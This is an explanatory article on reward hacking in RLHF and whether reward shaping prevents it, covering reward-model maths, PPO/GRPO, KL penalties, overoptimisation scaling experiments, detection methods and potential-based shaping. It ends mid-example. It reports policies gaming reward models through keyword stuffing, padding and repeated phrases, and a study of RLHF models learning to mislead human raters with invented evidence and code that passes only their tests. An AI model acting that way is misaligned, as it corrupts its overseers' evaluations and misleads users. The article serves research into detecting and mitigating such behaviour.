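# Reward shaping against reward hacking in RLHF: what it can and cannot prevent

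## How RLHF computes its reward and where shaping enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than define one. Developers collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, train a second network to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to write responses that the second network scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT in 2022, and the release of ChatGPT made the method widely known.

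The reward model's score only approximates what people want, and training strongly optimizes the language model to raise it. The score can keep rising while the language model's answers stay the same or get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward shaping is one family of remedies that leaves the reward model unchanged but alters its score before the language model learns from it, by rescaling it, capping it or subtracting penalties. How much this can achieve depends on what the score measures and how the training algorithm uses it to update the language model.

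Language models are now trained with other kinds of reinforcement learning besides RLHF. For mathematics and code, developers mostly use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs the tests. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue that learned scores remain valuable for open-ended work such as counselling or fiction, where no program can check quality and nobody can fully define it.

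### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe, following InstructGPT, in three steps. First, developers take a model that has only learnt to continue text and fine-tune it on good example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of extending them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a frozen copy of the SFT model later serves as the reference policy. Second, they sample responses to many prompts, ask people which ones are better, and train a reward model on those choices. Third, they train the SFT model, now called the policy, to score well on the reward model. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the third step.

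The reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. To fit that number to human choices, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every item i a hidden strength pᵢ greater than zero and puts the probability that a judge prefers i to j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If each strength is the exponential of a score, p = eʳ, the probability depends only on the difference between two scores. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂:

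P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the first response scores one point higher than the second, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 73%. A two-point lead gives 88% and a five-point lead gives 99.3%. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs of a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻.

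A response's score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the training loss. The added constant could even differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison pairs two responses to the same prompt. The data don't determine how scores for a cooking question compare with scores for a legal one, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. The meaningful quantity is the centred reward, which is the score of a response minus the score of a reference response to the same prompt, and this difference is the quantity inside σ.

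Even the differences between scores match human judgement only loosely. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the shortfall is probably noise in the human judgements. When two of the paper's authors independently judged 200 pairs of responses from another dataset, they agreed on only 78%. The rest is real error in the model, and the policy will be trained on scores that contain it. The reward model's unmodified score is therefore called the proxy reward. It stands in for the intended objective, which is what the developers want from responses, and differs from it in unknown ways.

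### From a score to an update

The policy writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the reward model scores only the finished text. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this as a series of decisions in which every intermediate step typically earns zero and the last one earns the whole score. Developers also usually switch off discounting, the practice of counting later rewards for less, so the delay before a long response is scored doesn't reduce its reward. The score therefore combines accuracy, tone, length and everything else into one number and doesn't show which sentence earned it.

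Responses that hit the length limit before they finish need separate treatment, because a reward model's scores for cut-off text are unpredictable. Lambert describes the usual solution, which is to score only the responses that end properly and give the others a penalty. This is a small form of reward shaping, and many training runs include it, whether or not their developers call it that.

All policy-gradient algorithms make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A response's advantage is its reward minus the policy's usual reward on that prompt. PPO and GRPO, the two algorithms that matter most here, differ mainly in how they estimate that usual reward.

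Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. At each token, the critic predicts how much reward the rest of the response will earn, and training minimises the squared error of that prediction. A token's advantage measures how much better or worse the outcome was than the critic predicted, so PPO can give some tokens in a response more credit than others. PPO also limits the size of each step, using the ratio between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that generated the batch. A token stops contributing to the update once this ratio rises above 1 + ε if its advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if its advantage is negative. Fu and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has risen by a fifth. The limit applies only within a batch,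 so the policy can still move far over thousands of batches.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, has no critic. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses (Baldo and colleagues use 16), and the average score of the group plays the critic's part:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. The original version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that some later versions leave out. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. Suppose four responses score 2, 3, 3 and 8. Their mean is 4, so their advantages before any division are −2, −1, −1 and +4. The update moves the policy strongly towards the fourth response, whether it scored 8 because it was good or because of an error in the reward model. Adding 10 to all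 four scores would not change the advantages, and neither would doubling the scores if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. In the original version, therefore, reward shaping has an effect only if it alters the relative spacing of the scores within a group.

### The objective with its KL penalty

If developers simply maximised the proxy reward, training would follow it wherever it led. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy:

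maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference policy, and E is the average over prompts from the training set and responses that the policy writes to them. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy writes more responses that the reference policy would seldom write. The coefficient β scales the KL penalty. If the policy is 100 times as likely as the reference policy to write a response, the penalty for that response is 4.6β, or 0.46 points of reward when β is 0.1. Fu and colleagues set β to 0.005 in their main comparison, which reduces the penalty to 0.023 points, very little compared with a one-point lead on the reward model. The penalty adds up over tokens, so it can be much larger for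 a long response than this example suggests.

With PPO, developers usually build the KL penalty into the reward itself, token by token:

reward at token t = −β · log(π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)), plus r(x, y) if t is the last token

The notation y₍<t₎ means the tokens before t. Lambert explains that GRPO implementations usually put the KL penalty in the loss as a separate term, so it isn't included when rewards are compared within the group. The penalty is then not strictly part of the reward, but the training objective still weighs it against the reward, and β sets its weight.

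### What reward hacking looks like

Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the intended objective unimproved or make it worse. Many papers call it overoptimisation.

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to freeze cooked rice. If the preferred answers in the reward model's training pairs often contained words such as "safe", "evidence" and "step by step", the reward model may have learned to assign higher rewards to the words themselves. The policy may then learn to write "Safe, evidence-based, step-by-step guidance: clear, trusted food-safety evidence for safe, helpful steps." This is keyword stuffing, and it doesn't answer the question. If the longer answer usually won, the policy may instead write six paragraphs about the history of refrigeration, varieties of rice, the chemistry of starch and the merits of different containers without saying yes or no. Either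 response could outscore a plain "Yes, if you cool it quickly first."

When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to write stories against a reward model alone, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, regardless of the prompt. In their counselling task, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. Fu and colleagues ran PPO on an unshaped proxy reward and got answers more than twice as long as those of the SFT model. A judge model preferred the PPO answers in 0.37% of comparisons.

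A feature of the text does not prove reward hacking by itself, however. The most successful run in the comparison by Fu and colleagues also lengthened its answers by about a third, and it still beat the SFT model in 71% of comparisons after an adjustment for length. Similarly, one reply that begins with "Okay" is fine, but it is a fault if most replies begin that way because the reward model gives that opening a higher score. A developer therefore has to look at many responses together and have some evidence of quality other than the proxy reward.

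### Two meanings of reward shaping

The term "reward shaping" predates RLHF, and its older meaning can mislead. In classical reinforcement learning, designers typically trust the reward but find it too rare to learn from. An agent in a maze may receive nothing until it finds the exit by chance, so its designers add small rewards for getting closer. In the traditional definition given by Yang and colleagues, shaping speeds up learning, or steers the agent towards desired behaviour, "without substantially altering the optimal policy". For one class of added terms, it has been proved that the best policy does not change at all.

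In RLHF the reward is the very thing that developers have reason to distrust. The policy that maximises the proxy reward may well be the keyword stuffer, and a shaping term that preserved the best policy would merely help training to reach it sooner. Developers who shape rewards against hacking therefore usually mean to change what training optimises. Subtract a charge for length, for instance, and a different policy comes out best, one that they hope lies nearer to the intended objective. (Some shaping of language models does stay close to the classical sense, such as extra rewards for progress through the steps of a problem.)

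Developers choose the shaping terms with the same fallible judgement they used to choose the original reward, so the new terms may not work as intended. Yang and colleagues warn that each added component gives the policy something new to exploit. They cite a boat-racing game in which the agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. A length penalty can be exploited too, since the policy can easily avoid it by leaving out half the answer.

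### Five kinds of shaping term

In RLHF, then, reward shaping means any change to the reward signal between the reward model's score and the policy update. It leaves the reward model's own parameters alone, which separates it from retraining the reward model on better data. It also needs an explicit score to work on. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on the human comparisons without a separate reward model, offers no such score. Most shaping terms fit into one expression:

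shaped reward = f(r(x, y)) − penalties(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The five kinds differ in how much developers must know about the reward model's errors before they start.

- Transforms of the score replace r with some function f of it, as when Fu and colleagues pass the centred reward through a sigmoid so that very high scores earn almost nothing extra.
- Limits on policy movement, chiefly the KL penalty, charge for distance from the reference policy without regard to what is wrong with the reward.
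- Penalties for known flaws subtract an amount for a fault that developers can already describe, such as excess length, or, in one of the strategies that *IR³* (2026) proposes, for the component of the reward that its analysis has traced to hacking.
- Penalties for reward-model uncertainty lower the score of a response when there are signs that the score is unreliable, for instance when several reward models disagree about it.
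- Penalties for behaviour discovered during training come out of the run itself, as in the method of Baldo and colleagues, where a language model examines a sample of responses every five steps and describes any pattern that the reward model seems to be rewarding wrongly, and a judge model's verdicts then cost each response half a point per pattern.

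## Measuring whether the policy is exploiting the reward model

The average proxy reward climbs in nearly every RLHF run, whether the answers improve or the policy learns to stuff them with keywords. Developers usually plot the KL divergence from the reference policy next to the reward, but a policy can move the same distance towards better answers or worse ones. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the two curves together don't reveal a decline in quality, and production teams often skip independent evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a typical pattern in which the run looks healthy while scores on outside evaluations peak and then fall.

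Other training statistics are little help in detecting reward hacking. *EvalStop* (2026) used simulated training curves to test a rule that stops a run when its training loss levels off. The rule caught 38.3% of the runs with reward hacking but also stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at about the same stage in both. The remaining option is to use measures of quality that training doesn't optimise.

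### The gold-reward-model experiment

An experiment that follows dozens of runs would need far too many human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth instead. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the design by analogy, since a small model imitating a large one resembles a large reward model imitating people.

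Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling the policy stays as it is: it writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence of this procedure is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000. The second way was PPO, with no KL penalty in any experiment but one. Under both methods the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gain in gold score over the initial policy:

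best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

PPO: gain = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a (α in the paper) governs the early gains, and b (β) governs how fast exploitation reduces them. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000 well. The PPO formula also fitted well, but it can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

If a = 1 and b = 0.4 in the PPO formula (values chosen only for illustration), the gain peaks where its derivative, a − b·log d − b, is zero. That happens at log d = a/b − 1 = 1.5, so d is 4.5, the KL divergence is 20 and the gain is 1.8. The gain falls to 1.3 at a KL divergence of 64 and to zero at 148, where the policy is no better than the SFT model. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score eventually grows roughly in proportion to d, so the reward on the training curve would nearly triple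 as the KL divergence rose from 20 to 148.

Whatever the values of a and b, the formula implies that stopping at half the KL divergence of the curve's peak gives up about 5% of the best possible gain, and continuing to double that divergence loses about 8%. The whole gain is gone only at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. A developer who evaluates regularly therefore has some room for error in deciding when to stop. A single evaluation at the end can't show whether the run is still improving or passed its peak long ago.

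### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy reward model, and b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Small changes in b have large effects. In the example above, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 doubles the KL divergence at the peak and raises the best gain from 1.8 to 2.2.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while making four passes over the same ones did not help. Policy size mattered less than the team expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

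In the result most relevant to reward shaping, Gao and colleagues repeated the PPO run with several values of β, the KL penalty coefficient. A larger β made the policy settle closer to the reference policy, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was the same as in the run without a penalty. The proxy score was higher, so the gap between the two scores was wider. For the gold score, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they tested only one set-up. If it holds elsewhere, a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy but doesn't improve the gold score at a given distance.

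KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing algorithms. PPO took far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to reach its peak and to decline from it, so a safe limit for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, and both were normally distributed, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score and never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout that data but stop being better at lengths it doesn't contain.

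### Later gold-model experiments

Later experiments found the same rise and fall in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. The decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Dropping the explicit reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization, and it leaves no explicit reward score to shape.

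Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the best-of-n peak on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. The peak gain grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The fit was close, though for the smallest proxy plain log M did about as well. Their theoretical model puts a ceiling on the gain:

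gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread of gold scores, and p is the share of possible responses that would suit a given prompt. While K is smaller than the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy can still improve the answers. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further movement, and the policy risks exploiting the proxy. Ten times as much data raises this threshold by only about 2.3. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train a policy. PPO also uses KL divergence less efficiently than these methods, so the threshold is not a suitable limit for a PPO run.

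A gold model is itself only a reward model, and it can disagree with people. The one used in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agreed with human choices in 75.2% of validation pairs. Gao and colleagues give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a ponderous definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. When the proxy and the gold model share a weakness, exploiting it can raise both scores, so the experiment measures the exploitation as improvement.

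### Judges, counts and benchmarks

In a real training run, no score is true by definition, so developers have to combine imperfect measures. A larger reward model that isn't used in training can replace the gold model, with the weakness just described. A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is less useful. The same 2026 survey cites work on reward models that write out their reasoning before they score. On validation tasks, these models beat ones that answer directly, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against them.

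An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to compare two responses. It is practical to run on hundreds of prompts at every checkpoint, and it can detect that an answer doesn't address the question. But the judge has usually been trained on human preferences too, so it may favour the same confident tone or neat lists as the reward model. The policy's win rate and proxy reward then rise together as it exploits both models. Using a judge from a different model family reduces this overlap but doesn't remove it. Judges can also favour the response shown first, so careful evaluators run every comparison in both orders.

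Length is the best-known of these shared preferences, and evaluators can adjust for it by calculating a length-controlled win rate. They fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's verdict from which policy wrote the response and the difference in length, then use it to estimate the win rate if the lengths were equal. The adjustment corrects only for length, so flattery and formatting can still affect the win rate. It can also overcorrect, because a longer answer sometimes wins by containing more of what the user needed.

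Counts of known shortcuts, such as average length or the share of replies with the same opening, are easy to compute and interpret, but they can't reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to count. The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had learnt to give high scores to responses that contained apologies, which few developers would have thought to count. Developers can partly address this by comparing how often every short phrase appears in the policy's responses and in the SFT model's, then inspecting the phrases whose frequency has grown most. That would catch apologies and "galactic", but it would miss an increase in invented evidence, since the wording differs each time.

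Scores on external benchmarks with checkable answers don't depend on anyone's taste, so a persuasive wrong answer gets no credit. But these benchmarks cover only some of what a policy does, and its advice to users could get worse while its mathematics score stays the same. A falling score may also have a cause other than exploitation of the reward model, because training on one kind of task can reduce skill at another.

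### How far human raters can be trusted

Human ratings come closest to the intended objective, but raters with limited time have weaknesses, and the reward model learns from their judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy trained on such a reward model would also fool people. They chose two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test in the benchmark.

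The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own. 35 freelancers and 10 students judged 250 questions per task without knowing which model had written the output. They had three minutes for an argument, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run. They earned more for correct verdicts.

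| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

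Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isolates how convincing the wrong outputs were. With the task-specific reward model, raters choosing between two answers did worse than chance. On programming, raters spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's work, so they weren't being careless. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the raters' three to five tests but failed the full set.

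In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the reading experiment and found serious faults in the experiment. The software cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the policy, and by GPT-4o's assessment 86–88% of the examples then lacked the information needed to answer, so the policy could seldom work out the right answer. The reward model was never given the story, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded good. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained policy gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time, which a simple count of its answers would have revealed.

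The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and switching to a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, along with the proxy reward. When they restored the truncation but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't retrain in the other two settings or repeat the human study. In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, the original team argues that withholding the story realistically imitates supervisors who have no time to check long sources, and notes that truncation is common in reinforcement-learning software.

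The raters' error rates are still sound measurements of how people judged those outputs. They show that paid, motivated evaluators can approve more wrong answers after RLHF than before, but not how often an ordinary run would have this effect, since this policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The programming result is less compromised, though the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code.

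### Automatic detectors

Several groups have looked for signs of reward hacking that don't depend on anyone judging quality. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports that the policy's internal activations differed visibly between eight responses that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. This was a small test, and the researchers had already sorted the responses. Wen and colleagues tried a similar idea using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. It detected flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but did little better than chance on the group's own RLHF model.

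Another approach is to have a language model read the training outputs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on six controlled runs in which a model scored responses against written criteria. Monitors that applied a fixed procedure at each step raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing them the proxy score didn't make them more accurate. General-purpose coding agents often recognised hacking but placed its start much too early or too late. Such detectors can point to responses worth reading, but these results don't justify relying on one to conclude that a run is free of hacking.

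### A minimal procedure

A workable routine combines cheap measures taken constantly with expensive ones taken occasionally:

- At every step, log the proxy reward before any shaping, the shaped reward, the KL divergence, response length and the share of responses cut off at the limit. The unshaped score is essential, because a cap can hold the shaped reward steady while the policy keeps pushing the raw score up.
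- At about twenty evenly spaced checkpoints, sample new responses to the same 500 held-out prompts and have an independent judge compare them with the SFT model's, in both orders and with an adjustment for length. This takes 20,000 judgements. Run the phrase comparison and a small set of checkable tasks on the same checkpoints.
- At the checkpoint with the best win rate and at the last one, ask people to rate responses without knowing their source. Give them time and reference material, and mix in questions with known answers so that their false-approval rate can be measured.

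The responses have to be new at each checkpoint. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracking how well the proxy agrees with an independent measure of quality, and warns that agreement on old cases can stay high even after the policy starts producing behaviour those cases don't contain.

The clearest evidence of reward hacking is a proxy reward that keeps rising while an independent measure falls from its best value by more than sampling error. With 500 prompts and win rates near 50%, two checkpoints can differ by about six points by chance, so it is sensible to require a larger fall at two consecutive checkpoints. If the proxy rises while the win rate stays flat, the policy may also be hacking the reward, since the definition includes proxy gains that leave the objective unimproved, or the judge may be unable to detect further improvement. Somebody needs to read the responses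 to tell which. If the judge's win rate rises while accuracy on checkable tasks falls, either the policy is fooling the judge or it is losing skills for some other reason, and human ratings with known answers can help distinguish these. If the proxy and the independent measure fall together, unstable training is the more likely cause.

The same log can be used to test a shaping term fairly. Plotting the independent measure against KL divergence, with and without the term, shows whether the term raised the peak or only slowed the policy's progress along the same curve, as the KL penalty did for Gao and colleagues. Comparing the two runs only at their final step can't distinguish these effects, since the slower run may look better only because it is not as far past its peak.

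## Working out whether shaping can reach the flaw

Developers can work out part of a shaping term's effect before training. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra show whether and how a term changes that solution. A term that doesn't change the solution can't remove a flaw in the reward, whatever its coefficient.

### Potential-based shaping

Bonuses that look helpful can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learnt to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it could collect the bonus again on every lap.

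Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually estimates how close the state is to the goal. Each step from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. An agent that rides away from the goal pays back what it earned by approaching. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved a converse: for a designer who knows nothing about the environment or the original reward, no other kind of bonus on individual steps carries this guarantee.

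The proof is especially short for a language model. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, each action appends one token, and γ is 1. Let s₀ be the prompt x and s_T the finished response. Over the whole response, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₍T−1₎)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(x)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. For the sum to depend only on the prompt, Φ must have the same value for every finished response, including those that stop at the length limit. If that value is zero, the sum is −Φ(x). For example, suppose the prompt has a potential of 1. A response that passes through potentials of 4 and 2 before ending at 0 earns +3, −2 and −2. One that passes through −6 before ending at 0 earns −7 and +6, so both responses total −1.

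Shaping of this kind therefore replaces r(x, y) with r(x, y) − Φ(x). This leaves the best response to each prompt unchanged and lowers every policy's average reward by the same amount. The KL divergence depends only on the policy and the reference policy, so the KL-penalised objective also falls by that amount. The policies keep their order, and the same one is optimal at any β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, includes a lemma that two rewards have the same KL-penalised optimum if they differ only by a function of the prompt. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) and *ShiQ* (2025) extend the result to rewards on individual tokens.

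The guarantee holds whether the potential is sensible or absurd, and even if it changes during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. This is reassuring when the original reward is right, but when it is wrong, the guarantee also preserves the exploit. Suppose the policy keeps writing "evidence-based", and developers give a potential of −100 to every unfinished response that contains the phrase. The policy loses 100 points when it writes the phrase and gets all 100 back with the last token, so if keyword stuffing earned the highest total before, it still does.

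Potential-based shaping can only change how quickly training reaches the optimal policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates already include the potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this proof is for tabular Q-learning, which stores one value for each state and action. The proof therefore doesn't describe PPO exactly, but the intuition that shaping gives training a head start carries over. GRPO, in the form described earlier, doesn't get this head start, because −Φ(x) cancels when it subtracts the group's mean.

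### The condition on the final state

For language models, the guarantee depends entirely on the condition for finished responses. Text only grows, so each partial response has exactly one history, and developers can write any per-token bonus as a change in potential by defining Φ as the total bonus so far. The guarantee holds only if that total is the same for every finished response. A bonus of half a point for each completed reasoning step fails this test, because a response with ten steps earns four points more than a response with two. The policy can then earn reward by adding steps, as the bicycle agent did by adding laps.

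*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that shaping can change the optimal policy when episodes end at arbitrary potentials. Its own method deliberately leaves the final potentials non-zero despite this risk, because doing so has a stronger effect on learning speed.

Methods that spread the reward model's score over the tokens can easily change a response's total reward. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score using the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how heavily it drew on each token. In the basic version, each token receives its share of the final score, and the last token also receives the full score. The shares add up to the full score, so a response that used to receive 5 now receives 10. Doubling every reward doesn't change which response scores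 highest, but under a KL penalty it is the same as halving β. A second version avoids this by distributing a fraction w of the score across the tokens and giving the remaining 1 − w at the end. Every response then keeps its original total, so the objective doesn't change. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training, which helps only to the extent that raising the proxy reward also improves the responses.

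*RED* (2024) instead gives each token a reward equal to the change it makes in the reward model's score for the text so far. These rewards add up to the final score minus the score of an empty response, which depends only on the prompt. At the optimum, *RED* and the second version of the attention-based method leave reward hacking unchanged. The basic version of the attention-based method can make it worse, as any reduction in β can.

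To counter hacking, a shaping term must give different totals to different responses to the same prompt. The size of its effect depends on β.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where both sums run over all possible responses. Since r(y) = β log e^(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

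−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

The expression under π(y) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values needn't add up to 1. Dividing by their total Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) makes it one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

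The best policy therefore multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior belief about which response to give and e^(r/β) as the evidence. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies every e^(r/β) by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z, and this proves the potential-based result a second time.

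Z also cancels when the formula compares two responses. If a transform f replaces r with f(r), their odds are

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = (π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)) · e^((f(r₁) − f(r₂))/β)

Suppose f is order-preserving, so that a higher score always gives a higher transformed score. The exponent then has the same sign as r₁ − r₂. The transform can make the multiplier larger or smaller, but the transformed score still favours the same response as the raw score, relative to the reference policy. As β approaches zero, the response with the highest raw score ends up with all the probability, for any such f.

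The strength of the preference still matters a great deal. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two responses that people would prefer to a reference response with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%. If the reference response is already good, a reader would barely notice the difference between the two, and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably. With raw Bradley-Terry scores and β = 1, training multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by ten, compared with the reference policy. Their transformed reward, log σ(centred reward), reduces that factor to 1.01. Both factors grow as β shrinks, reaching about 11 billion and 1.09 at β = 0.1.

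The formula describes an ideal policy that can take on any distribution and has trained until it can improve no further. Actual runs stop well before this. With the β of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, a lead of one point would multiply the odds by e²⁰⁰, which no run achieves. The formula gives the direction in which training pushes the policy and the point where it would eventually settle, while the number of steps determines how close a run gets to that point.

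### A worked example

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible responses. A is good, B is ordinary, and C exploits the reward model. The reference policy produces A 30% of the time, B 69% and C 1%, and the reward model scores them 2, 0 and 5.

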